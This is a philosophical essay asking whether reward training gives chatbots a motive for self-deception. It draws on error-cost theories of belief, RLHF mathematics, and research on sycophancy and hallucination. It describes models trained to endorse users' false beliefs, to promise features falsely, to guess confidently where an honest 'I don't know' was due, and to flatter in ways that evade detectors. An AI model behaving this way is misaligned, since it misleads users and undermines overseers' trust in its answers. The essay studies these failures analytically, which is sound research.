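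| Person | Hypothesis | Cost of wrongly accepting | Cost of wrongly rejecting | Threshold | Response at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josh | The chocolate is untainted | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | Accepts |
| Josh, if the errors were equally bad | The chocolate is untainted | 9 | 9 | 0.5 | Rejects |
| Josh, working for fair trade | The chocolate is untainted | 36 | 9 | 0.8 | Rejects |
| Jealous husband | She is having an affair | 2 | 8 | 0.2 | Accepts |
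| Secure husband | She is having an affair | 8 | 2 | 0.8 | Rejects |

The rule's main advantage over the other accounts is that it treats straight and twisted cases alike. The jealous husband only has to dread misplaced trust more than misplaced suspicion. We don't have to suppose that he secretly wants his wife to have an affair, wants to believe that she is having one, or finds the belief soothing.

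The psychologists' theory is more complicated than the formula. It gives each hypothesis one threshold for accepting it and another for rejecting it, and a person whose confidence lies between the two keeps investigating. Both thresholds also depend on how much effort it takes to gather and think about more evidence. So Josh might stop reading as soon as he finds a reassuring article, but keep reading if the first article is unfavourable.

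### Why strong desires bias belief only sometimes

Mele can answer the selectivity problem by appealing to error costs, which can differ between people who have the same desire. *Self-Deception and the Selectivity Problem* (Jurjako 2013) discusses Mele's example of Gordon, a CIA agent accused of treason. Gordon's parents and colleagues all want him to be innocent and have the same evidence, but his parents conclude that he is innocent and his colleagues conclude that he is guilty. For the parents, it would be worse to condemn an innocent son than to trust a guilty one. For the colleagues, it would be worse to trust a traitor, because their lives may depend on the verdict.

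Bermúdez replies that the problem comes back. He could accept many hypotheses with little harm and would hate to reject them wrongly, and the evidence for them is weak enough to leave room for self-deception. Yet he deceives himself about only a few of them. Suppose that Gordon's mother would also much rather be wrongly optimistic than wrongly pessimistic about a lump in her neck, and that the evidence is about as strong as the evidence against her son. She might still face the facts about the lump. Bermúdez thinks that she deceives herself about Gordon because she intends to make herself believe he is innocent.

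Jurjako points out that this only moves the question to intentions. Many people form intentions and fail to carry them out, so Bermúdez would have to explain why some intentions to acquire a belief succeed and others fail. If the mother's desires and error costs were the same in both cases, he would also have to explain why she formed the intention about Gordon and not about the lump. He could say that she made a conscious decision, but few ordinary self-deceivers do anything so deliberate. He could also say that it was chance, but then her reasons wouldn't explain the intention.

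Patrizia Pedrini suggests that a person's intellectual values determine whether a desire lowers the standard of evidence she applies. Someone who really values truth and impartiality won't let it. Jurjako thinks this helps, but notes that a person can have a value without always acting on it. Someone who values truth may still give in to a strong enough desire, just as sugar is soluble even though it won't dissolve in saturated water. Since most people value truth only imperfectly, Pedrini's account still doesn't explain why they give in on one occasion and not on another.

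Jurjako concludes that Bermúdez is asking for too much, and this seems right. Psychological explanations hold only if other things are equal. Jennifer's desire for sweets can explain why she went to the shop, even though she has often wanted sweets and stayed at home. Likewise, error costs can explain the difference between Gordon's parents and his colleagues without predicting every case.

Still, Bermúdez draws a useful distinction between a cold bias, which has no motive and operates whatever the subject, and self-deception, which depends on the subject. People overestimate how many words begin with "r", and would presumably do much the same with "k". But a mother who trusts her son against the evidence may be sensible about other people's sons.

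### Whether an error-cost threshold is a motive

A person can follow the rule in the table without deceiving herself. A woman picking mushrooms might think that one has a 5% chance of being poisonous and throw it away, because eating a poisonous mushroom would be far worse than wasting a good one. She acts as if it were poisonous, but she still believes it is probably safe. Similarly, Josh might go on buying the chocolate while admitting that there is a 70% chance that the producer exploits farmers. We might call him selfish, but he wouldn't be self-deceived.

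Mele suggests that readers who think in degrees of belief should take "believes" to mean "is more than 50% confident". By that standard, Josh doesn't believe that the chocolate is untainted when he accepts this with 30% confidence. Error costs can produce self-deception only if they distort his view of the evidence as well as lower his threshold for acceptance. For example, Josh might pore over the producer's brochure, skim a critical report, and end up 60% confident when the evidence supports only 30%.

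Mele thinks that error costs do have this effect. A person who is more averse to one error than to the other may search mainly for evidence that protects him from it, pay more attention to that evidence, and interpret neutral facts as agreeing with it. He doesn't have to plan this or believe that it is a good way to avoid the error.

On Mele's account, the strength of a person's aversions helps to set the threshold, so the aversion is the motive and the threshold is one of its effects. The jealous husband's threshold is low because he dreads being betrayed. A smoke alarm has no aversion to fire, but its manufacturer may set it to go off at the slightest trace of smoke because a missed fire is much worse than a false alarm. A chatbot with a low threshold for saying "yes" could be like the husband or like the alarm, and a scoring rule used in training could give it that threshold with or without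 an aversion.

Mele's definition of cost supports this reading. The cost of a false belief is what the person could reasonably expect to lose by holding it, given his desires and beliefs, if he thought about such things. Josh doesn't need to calculate anything or feel a pang at the thought of giving up chocolate. But if he had no desires, neither error would have a cost for him.

### A checklist for a functional motive

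The cases suggest five features to look for in a functional motive. The list combines ideas from the rival accounts and isn't any one philosopher's view.

1. **The state favours an outcome.** This might be a fact about the world, the possession of a belief, or the avoidance of one kind of mistake.
2. **It affects how the believer treats evidence.** It influences what she looks for, notices or counts as support, and not just what she says or does.
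3. **Its effect varies with what is at stake while the evidence stays fixed.** Josh becomes harder to reassure when he takes the job in fair trade, although he has learnt nothing new about the chocolate.
4. **It is selective.** It biases beliefs that bear on the favoured outcome and mostly leaves unrelated beliefs alone.
5. **It belongs to the believer.** Allison's desire is about her daughter, but Allison is the one who has it. If Josh simply trusts a misleading brochure, the producer's wish to sell chocolate doesn't make him self-deceived.

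A state with all five features would be a good candidate for a motive. A state that lacked one of them might still qualify, such as an obsession that affected nearly everything a person believed. Some of the accounts also conflict with particular features or would require changes to them.

Nelkin would find the first item too broad, since she thinks only a desire to believe can be the motive. Someone who explains self-deception by emotion alone might drop that item, because jealousy could distort the husband's thinking without making him prefer any outcome. They might also drop the third, since a jealous man may go on suspecting his wife when he no longer has much to lose. Barnes and Johnston could accept that stakes matter, but only because higher stakes tend to make people more anxious.

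Someone who thinks that the motive is simply a desire for the belief to be true could accept the third item. Josh's new job doesn't change that desire, but he now has a second one, to keep his credibility, which opposes it. Only someone who identified the motive with the threshold itself would reject the second item, since a lower threshold needn't change how anyone interprets the evidence. Bermúdez would accept the fourth item but say that a state can satisfy it only with the help of an intention.

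None of the accounts gives a reason to reject the fifth item. In all of them, the motive belongs to the person who deceives herself, even when it concerns somebody else. This could be a difficulty for premise 3, because the shopping chatbot was rewarded for the simulated customer's satisfaction rather than a state of its own.

No item on the list requires feeling. Allison wants her daughter to do well even when she is thinking about something else and feels nothing in particular, and the costs in Mele's account don't depend on anyone feeling them. Anxiety and jealousy, however, may have to be felt. Philosophers who allow for unconscious emotions could look for a machine state that plays the same role as anxiety, including being reduced by the false belief. But if anxiety has to be felt, and Barnes is right that self-deception always serves to reduce it, then a chatbot without feelings can't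 deceive itself, no matter how closely its errors track what is at stake.

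## How reward shifts a model's answers

Reward can play the role of a motive only if it biases the model's answers, as premise 2 claims. Developers already use reward to change what a model says. More specifically, the premise requires reward to make a pleasing or confident falsehood more likely, and a true answer or an honest "I don't know" less likely.

### How a score changes the parameters

Suppose that, early in its training, the shopping chatbot generates four answers to the customer who insists on 5G. Two are an honest "no" and two are a false "yes". The reward model gives each "no" 0.2 and each "yes" 0.8. The training algorithm compares each score with a baseline. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several baselines, and the simplest is the average score of the batch, which here is 0.5.

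The algorithm changes the parameters by a rule called the policy gradient:

change in parameters ∝ (reward − baseline) × ∇ log(probability of the answer)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the term that begins with ∇ is the direction to move the parameters to make the answer more probable. The bracket is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for a "yes", so the algorithm moves the parameters slightly in that direction, and −0.3 for a "no", so it moves them the opposite way. The chatbot then writes new answers with its altered parameters and the process repeats, often for thousands of batches.

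Whether training makes an answer more common depends on how its score compares with those of the other answers. The honest "no" earned a positive score, but training makes it rarer because the false "yes" scored higher.

The simpler algorithms also give every token in an answer the same push. If a reply greets the customer warmly, quotes the right price and falsely promises 5G, a high score strengthens all of it. The false promise gains ground in the long run only if replies that contain it tend to score better than replies that don't. (Some algorithms train an extra network to estimate a separate value for each token, which makes the push more precise.)

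In this rule, the reward only multiplies a change to the parameters, and the finished chatbot normally never receives it as an input. If someone deleted the reward model after training, the chatbot would still promise 5G just as often. Reward is more like the past bonuses that shaped a salesman's habits than a bonus he thinks about while he talks to a customer, though the chatbot, unlike the salesman, never knew about its rewards.

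### How far the answers can move

If developers trained a model only to maximize reward, the optimal model would always give the highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and note that researchers have seen milder versions in practice, where models produce repetitive and less fluent text.

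The penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents this. Developers measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training then aims to maximise

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

where β is a positive number that the developers choose. A large β makes drifting expensive, while a small β lets reward dominate. This problem has an exact solution, in which each answer's probability satisfies

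new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

To turn these products into probabilities, we divide each of them by their sum, Z.

For example, suppose the starting model gives a true answer with probability 0.8 and a pleasing false one with probability 0.2. The true answer gets a reward of 0 and the false one gets 1. Since exp(0) = 1, the true answer keeps its weight of 0.8 whatever β is, and only the false answer's weight grows.

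| β | exp(1/β) | Weight of the true answer | Weight of the false answer | New probability of the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.8 | 1.48 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 54.60 | 0.8 | 10.92 | 0.93 |

The false answer becomes more likely than the true one when β drops below about 0.72. A model that initially answered correctly 80% of the time can therefore end up answering correctly less than 10% of the time, without any new evidence about the question.

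The result also depends on where the model starts. With β at 1, a model that begins at 50% for the false answer rises to 73%, whereas one that begins at 1% rises only to about 2.7%. If the starting model gives an answer no probability, multiplying by exp(reward/β) leaves it at zero, so reward can only make a falsehood more common if the model already had some tendency to produce it. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) makes the general point that training of this kind reweights answers the starting model already supports.

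The formula describes an ideal solution that real algorithms only approximate. They adjust one set of parameters for all questions, so a change that suits one question can also affect the answers to others. According to Lambert, many developers who train models to reason about problems with checkable answers now drop the KL penalty. The formula doesn't apply to that training, and nothing in the objective keeps the model near its starting point. The figures in the table therefore show the direction of the shift and what strengthens it, but they don't predict how far any particular chatbot will shift.

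### The same formula in economists' models of wishful thinking

Economists have used almost the same formula to describe people who believe what they would like to be true. In *Priors and Desires*, Mayraz (2011) starts from the beliefs that someone would hold if he had no stake in the matter, and proposes that his actual beliefs satisfy

belief in a state of the world ∝ unbiased probability × exp(ψ × payoff in that state)

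The number ψ measures how optimistic the person is. He is a realist when ψ is zero and a pessimist when it is negative. A pessimist, like the jealous husband, thinks the unwelcome possibility more likely than an impartial person would.

Mayraz gives as an example a study by Knox and Inkster, which found that racetrack bettors became more confident in a horse once they had committed to betting on it. They had learnt nothing new about the horse, but they now had a stake in its winning. If an impartial observer gives the horse a 20% chance, and the bettor's payoff is 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, the bettor gives it a 40% chance when ψ is 1 and a 93% chance when ψ is 4. These are the numbers from the table, because ψ has the same mathematical role as 1/β.

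Caplin and Leahy (2016), in *Wishful Thinking*, reach a similar result in a different way. The people in their model enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, so they gain by interpreting evidence optimistically, but the model penalizes beliefs that stray too far from the objective probabilities. The penalty is measured by the KL divergence, as in RLHF. When a person initially considers every state equally likely, the interpretation that suits him best has the exponential form. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) later included both accounts in a more general model.

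These economists weren't modelling RLHF and didn't make this comparison, but their formulas closely match the RLHF formula. Mayraz observes that his formula is formally identical to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, so an optimist reasons as if the payoff were evidence. Korbak and colleagues interpret the RLHF formula the same way, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

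Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly as Mayraz's model predicts. In an experiment, Mayraz showed participants a chart of an asset's past prices and paid them for accurately predicting a later price. Some participants also received more money the higher that price was, while others received more the lower it was. Those who stood to gain from high prices made significantly higher predictions. The bias was smaller when the chart left less uncertainty, but it didn't depend on how much participants could earn by being accurate.

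Mayraz's formula describes a shift in beliefs, whereas the RLHF formula describes a shift in outputs, so it doesn't show that RLHF makes a model a wishful thinker. A bettor whose belief is 0.65 is 65% confident that his horse will win, but a chatbot that gives the false answer 65% of the time may still contain information that strongly favours the true one. Whether such information remains after training is a separate question.

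The payoffs also depend on different things. The bettor collects only if the horse wins, so he wants it to win. The chatbot earned its reward for saying that the phone had 5G, whether or not it did. A salesman on commission could have the same incentive while privately expecting the customer to be disappointed. The people in Caplin and Leahy's model are somewhat closer to the chatbot, since they benefit from a belief before anyone knows whether it is true. But their benefit still comes from holding a belief, and the formula for RLHF has no term for beliefs.

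### Why judges reward agreement

The formula favours whatever earns high scores, which can do harm because judges don't always score true answers highest. Much of the early evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found sycophancy in five of the leading assistants of the time, across several kinds of writing task. In data on human preferences, they also found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities (reported in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026).

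Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for this preference. A judge might choose an agreeable answer because it seems more supportive or spares the user embarrassment, even if the judge knows the user is wrong. Or the judge might share the user's mistake and so think the agreeable answer is correct. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when users judge the answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than independent judging, but they haven't tested it.

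A judge may reject an answer because it is false, because it is badly laid out or because it interrupts the conversation with a doubt. The reward model has to represent all of these objections with a single number, which doesn't record the judge's reason. In *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, Parris (2026) argues that this may teach models to hide their uncertainty as well as to reduce their errors. The hypothesis is plausible, but Parris reports no experiments and presents it as a proposal for others to test.

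In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after it proved too flattering and too quick to agree with users. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI wrote that year that behaviour had deteriorated because post-training gave too much weight to short-term signals of preference. Premise 2 would lead us to expect this. But the explanation is a company's diagnosis of its own product, and to know how much of the flattery came from those signals, we would need to compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without them.

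### When training makes a model more sycophantic

A preference for agreement among judges doesn't automatically make the trained model more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues work out the conditions under which it does. They consider questions in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that endorse it and those that correct it. If the starting model endorses the belief with probability p, their result for the exponential formula is

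change in probability of agreeing = p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

Here M₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, M₀ is the same average over its correcting answers, and Z is the total weight as before. (Our β is the inverse of the β used by Shapira and colleagues.) We can check the result against the first row of the table by treating the pleasing false answer as the agreeing one. Then p is 0.2, M₁ is 2.72, M₀ is 1 and Z is 1.34, which gives a change of about 0.20. This matches the false answer's rise from 0.20 to 0.40 in the table.

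The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is equally likely to give either kind of answer, and close to zero when it is almost certain to give one of them. So a starting model that reliably corrects a mistake, whatever the user seems to think, has little sycophancy for reward to amplify. Mayraz's participants were likewise less biased when the chart left them less uncertain.

Sycophancy rises if M₁ is greater than M₀ and falls if it is smaller. Under weak pressure, meaning a large β, the kind of answer with the higher average reward becomes more common. Under strong pressure, a few exceptionally high scores can outweigh the average. For example, if every correction scores 0.5, while nine out of ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 2, corrections have the higher average, 0.5 to 0.2. With β at 2, M₁ is 1.17 and M₀ is 1.28, so training makes the model less sycophantic. With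 β at 0.5, M₁ is 6.36 and M₀ is 2.72, so training makes it more sycophantic. Strong training could therefore increase sycophancy even when judges usually prefer corrections, if they score a few agreeing answers very highly.

To connect rewards with judges' choices, Shapira and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, on which reward models commonly rely. It assumes that the probability of a judge preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

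probability of preferring answer 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward 1 − reward 2)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. The pleasing falsehood in the table has a reward of 1, so judges would prefer it to the truth about 73% of the time. With β at 0.25, training on this fairly modest preference produces a model that gives the falsehood 93% of the time.

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can reveal a preference for agreement. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers the agreeing answer, and average over the pairs. If the average is positive, the learned reward favours agreement. The average can be negative even when judges prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose judges choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where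 agreeing would be dangerous. The nine pairs contribute about 0.41 each, or 3.65 in total, and the tenth contributes −4.60. The average is negative, so the learned reward favours correction.

These theorems make the strong assumptions that the reward model can fit unlimited comparisons without restriction and that training reaches the exact optimum. The link from judges' preferences to the trained model's behaviour also assumes weak optimisation pressure. The log-odds result further assumes that judges choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, although Shapira and colleagues prove a version that allows for some misfit if the preference for agreement is large enough to outweigh it.

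### What reward models prefer in practice

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer, or a challenge to the model's first reply that ended "Are you sure?". For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models.

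On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The reward models favoured the correction on most questions, so RLHF does not reward flattery across the board. But a model that is rewarded for endorsing mistakes on about a third of such questions has many chances to learn the habit. The experimenters produced the answers by instructing a model to agree or to correct, and a chatbot without those instructions might make its agreement either more or less appealing.

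They then used a method called best-of-N to check whether these scores predicted how selection by reward would change the answers. In this method, a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Because this changes no parameters, it isolates the effect of selection. It is an exception to the rule that reward plays no part when the model answers, but the model that writes the answers still doesn't receive the scores. As N increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on questions where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where it had favoured correction.

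This is good evidence for premise 2 because it predicts the direction of the change for each question. If selecting among answers made any model more agreeable, sycophancy should have increased on both sets of questions. Shapira and colleagues also found that a model that had only imitated sample answers was less sycophantic than a version that had also gone through reinforcement learning.

Imitation can make a model much less truthful without any reward. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, took four models with up to about seven billion parameters through the usual stages of post-training, using a general dataset of human preferences. They tested truthfulness with 817 multiple-choice questions designed to catch common misconceptions. Accuracy fell by 25% on average over the whole process, but most of the fall came in the first stage, when the models were imitating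 answers that people had preferred. The models were small and are now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But if a chatbot is less truthful than the text predictor it started from, imitation may be the cause, and only comparing the models before and after the reward stage can show what the reward contributed.

If the reward for agreement is the problem, developers could subtract it. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, the one closest to ordinary RLHF is to deduct a fixed penalty from the reward for every agreeing answer to a given question. In the table's example, the penalty would be 1, which cancels the false answer's advantage and returns it to 20%. But this method requires detecting agreement reliably during training. Models can agree by framing or omission, and a model trained against a faulty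 detector may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

### Why a confident guess beats "I don't know"

Reward can also favour confident answers when no one prefers to hear a falsehood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

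"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with probability p of being right expects p points from a guess and none from a blank. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and a wrong guess scores no lower than "I don't know".

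This changes if errors cost something. If a wrong answer loses k points, the expected score of a guess is p − k(1 − p), which is greater than zero only when

p > k / (1 + k)

This is the error-cost rule that gave Josh his threshold for the chocolate. Here a wrong answer loses k points, and withholding a right one forfeits 1 point. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. They recommend that tests state the penalty in the instructions so that a model can adjust its caution.

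Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a fabrication.

A benchmark isn't a training reward, however. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for a general audience, says that evaluations don't directly cause models to make things up. Benchmarks presumably affect training because developers want good results on them and choose their training methods accordingly. The effect is direct when developers use right-or-wrong grading as the reward.

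Suppose a model is asked many questions of a kind it guesses right 30% of the time, and that it guesses on half of them and says "I don't know" to the rest. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, its average reward is 0.15. Each "I don't know" scores 0.15 below this baseline, so the policy gradient makes it less probable. Wrong guesses also score 0.15 below the baseline, but right guesses score 0.85 above it, so a guess scores 0.15 above it on average. The model will therefore guess more and more, although it has never calculated that guessing earns more reward. If wrong guesses lost a point, a guess would score −0.4 on average, the baseline would be −0.2, and training would favour "I don't know".

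Guessing of this kind can begin before any reward is given. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training alone produces falsehoods, even when the text has no errors, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to give false answers to at least a fifth of questions about birthdays. Right-or-wrong scoring then removes the incentive to replace these guesses with an admission of ignorance. But the same paper also cites research in which RLHF and related methods made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

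It is harder to show that reward models trained on human preferences favour confident wording in itself. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) asserts that RLHF rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, and Parris's hypothesis is similar. Both claims are plausible, since a judge who can't check an answer may take confidence as a sign of knowledge. A proper test would give a reward model pairs of answers that make the same claim and differ only in how sure they sound. It would also have to test true and false claims separately, because a preference for confident truths over hesitant ones could be reasonable.

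### Scoring confidence and newer models

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of their work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that confident falsehoods persist even in state-of-the-art models. They again blame tests that count only accuracy.

Developers have also begun to train models with rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct. A sound check doesn't reward a false answer for being pleasing, so this training should put less pressure on a model to flatter. Shapira and colleagues would call any remaining bias a mistake in how the check was specified, since it could no longer come from a judge's tastes. But a check that returns only "right" or "wrong" still rewards guessing. A model trained both ways could therefore have learnt to please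 its judges and to present guesses as knowledge.

Rewards can also favour an accurate report of uncertainty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) takes up the idea of training models to reason about their own uncertainty rather than rewarding correctness alone. One standard tool for this purpose is the Brier score, which asks for a stated confidence c along with the answer and charges a penalty of (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

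p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

and this is lowest when c equals p. A model whose answer has a 30% chance of being right expects a penalty of 0.21 if it claims 30% confidence, and of 0.57 if it claims 90%. Under this reward, training would make the bluff less probable by the same process that makes it more probable under right-or-wrong scoring.

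## Whether reward supplies a motive or only a cause

Reward can make the shopping chatbot more likely to falsely promise 5G, but something can cause a bias without being a motive for it. Premise 3 claims that the reward is a functional motive or installs one. Reward changes the parameters during training, whereas a motive would have to operate while the chatbot reads the table and answers the customer.

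### The comparison with natural selection

Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because those of our ancestors who sought out ripe fruit got more energy and left more descendants. Their reproductive success explains why somebody today wants a second slice of cake, but she isn't trying to have more children when she takes it.

Reward may have shaped a chatbot's dispositions without being its motive, much as reproductive success shaped people's. Under the policy gradient rule, training strengthens whatever dispositions led to high-scoring answers, and those needn't include a desire for reward. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on what it means to have goals, discusses Alex Turner's version of this objection, which is that reward is not the optimization target. On this view, a trained system needn't be trying to get what its training maximized. The essay adds that the system goes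 on acting after training stops but no longer learns, whereas people do both all the time.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern disagrees, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some systems fit that description. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) describes an algorithm called R-Max, which keeps one table of where each action leads and another of how much reward to expect there. It looks several steps ahead and picks the action that begins the most rewarding sequence, so each choice depends on expected reward. An ordinary chatbot has no such table, and an algorithm designed to raise average reward can produce a network that simply tends to agree with people.

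The reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as the maximization of a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among the dogmas of the field. Even if it is true, it does little to show that reward supplies a motive. We could describe the woman with the cake as maximizing some quantity, but it wouldn't follow that she wants that quantity.

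A better reply accepts the comparison with natural selection, which isn't anybody's motive but gave animals motives such as hunger and fear. If reward works similarly, it could have given a language model motives too. The comparison therefore counts only against the claim that reward is itself the motive.

### Dretske on structuring causes and desire

The philosopher Fred Dretske's work suggests that even a past cause can be part of a creature's reasons. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he distinguishes what triggers a behaviour from what structures it. When a visitor presses a doorbell, this triggers the ring. The electrician's wiring is a structuring cause, because it explains why the button rings a bell instead of turning on a light. In the shop, the customer's question triggers the false "yes", and the rewards given in training are part of the structuring cause.

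Dretske thinks that reasons explain behaviour by explaining how it came to be structured. Butlin illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. If the bird pecks at the pellet and likes the taste, learning connects that state to pecking, partly because the state correlates with red pellets. According to Dretske, the state then represents red pellets, and the bird pecks because of what the state represents. A follower of Dretske can therefore answer the objection that reward merely explains why the chatbot is disposed to say "yes" by replying that reasons, too, explain why dispositions exist.

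However, this doesn't make the reward a desire. For Dretske, a basic desire is a state of the animal that makes some outcome reinforcing. A thirsty rat will press a lever more often if doing so gets it water, but a rat that has just drunk enough will learn little from the same reward. Thirst makes water reinforcing, so thirst is the desire and water is its object.

The chatbot's score is more like the drop of water given to the rat, and it is hard to find anything like thirst in the chatbot. Pleasing answers were reinforcing because the developers used a reward model that gave them high scores. If the reward model had scored blunt answers higher, the same network would have started learning to be blunt. The reward model that made pleasing answers reinforcing was outside the chatbot, whereas the rat's thirst is in the rat.

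Dretske's distinction still applies after the parameters stop changing, because past rewards still explain why the question leads to a "yes". His account of desire fits less well, because nothing can reinforce behaviour in a network that no longer learns, so none of its states can make an outcome reinforcing. He could say that a desire needs to have played this role only when the behaviour was learnt, but the chatbot doesn't seem to have had such a state even then.

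Dretske himself would have had a more general doubt. As Butlin notes, Dretske thought genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because he believed that intelligence has to come from learning and that an artificial thing can't be a product of learning. This is a weak objection to a language model, since its developers train its abilities rather than writing them by hand.

### Schroeder on desire and the learning system

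Timothy Schroeder connects desire with reward more directly in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), where he argues that to desire something is to represent it as a reward. Philosophers often explain desire by its effect on action or by the pleasure of getting what one wants, but Schroeder thinks these are only typical effects of a desire. In his technical sense, something is a reward for a creature if representing it tends to produce the signal that drives a certain kind of learning. In people, dopamine carries this signal. Allison desires her daughter's success because the thought that her daughter is doing well contributes to the signal, whether or not she thinks of the success as a reward.

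RLHF has a similar structure. The reward model represents an answer internally and turns that representation into a score, which drives learning. So if anything here desires pleasing answers in Schroeder's sense, it is the whole system of assistant, reward model and training algorithm. The assistant alone would not have the desire, because it is only the part that the score changes. Schroeder's theory would fit the assistant better if developers had it judge its own answers, since its own representations would then produce the score.

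A model whose parameters no longer change has no learning signal of this kind, so Schroeder's theory seems to imply that it has no desires. The theory may be too strict, because a woman who lost the capacity for reward-based learning overnight might well still want coffee the next morning. Schroeder could reply that her thought of coffee would still contribute to a learning signal if the damaged part of her brain were working.

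The same reply doesn't work for the chatbot, because nothing in the chatbot determines which answers would be rewarded. If its developers resumed training, that would depend on the reward model they used this time, which might penalize flattery.

A frozen chatbot might still meet a version of Schroeder's condition, because language models can adapt to earlier parts of a conversation without any change to their parameters. If a customer's thanks made the chatbot more likely to repeat whatever had come just before, then representing thanks would function somewhat like a reward. To support premise 3, researchers would have to show that thanks had this effect as praise, and not just as evidence that the chatbot's answer was correct.

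### Butlin on agency and training history

Butlin asks the more basic question of whether trained systems are agents at all. He starts from Dretske's conditions and argues that they are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a network that labels images, meets them because it learns to respond to pictures of pandas with the label "panda" through internal states that correlate with pandas. But it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

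AlexNet learns by supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the correct output for each input and the outputs have no effect on later inputs. A reinforcement learner finds out only how much reward it got, and its actions affect the situations it faces next. So it has to learn which actions lead to later rewards. Butlin explains how a system that plays Atari games does this. It keeps an estimate of the value of each action and moves the estimate in the direction of

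reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − (current estimate)

where γ is a number that discounts later rewards. Suppose that opening a door earns no points but leads to a room where the best action is worth 10. If γ is 0.9 and the system currently values opening the door at 0, the result is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The system raises its estimate, although opening the door has earned nothing in itself.

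Butlin concludes that an agent is something that has learnt to produce outputs through a process sensitive to their instrumental value, meaning what they contribute to later success. He denies that pre-training alone makes a language model an agent, because the model's outputs don't affect its inputs during that stage.

RLHF is harder to classify by this standard. If we treat a whole answer as one output, RLHF resembles a bandit problem, where a learner tries several levers to find which gives the most reward, and pulling one doesn't change what the learner faces next. Butlin says that systems for solving such problems generally aren't agents. But the chatbot writes its answer token by token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Training can therefore make an opening such as "Great choice" more likely because of what follows from it. Butlin accepts that a method can be sensitive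 to instrumental value even if it keeps no record of what each action leads to, so RLHF may be enough by this standard. Training over whole conversations is a clearer case, because what the chatbot says then affects what the customer says next.

Butlin also thinks that systems frozen after training are still agents, because their outputs still result from the right kind of learning. This supports premise 3, since a goal acquired in training could remain after training ends.

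But he accepts the odd consequence that a network trained by supervised learning to copy everything a reinforcement learner does wouldn't be an agent, because its own training wasn't sensitive to instrumental value. By the same reasoning, two chatbots could have identical parameters and only one be an agent. That may be acceptable for agency, but not for a functional motive, which has to affect how the model handles evidence. Two identical networks would handle the same table in the same way.

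Agency alone isn't enough for a motivated bias. The Atari player may have the goal of a high score, but that gives us no reason to think it misreads the screen when it is losing.

### Four candidates for the motive

At least four things could be the chatbot's motive:

- the reward signal itself
- a learned pull towards agreement or confidence
- a learned aim of getting reward
- the motive of a character that the chatbot has learnt to play

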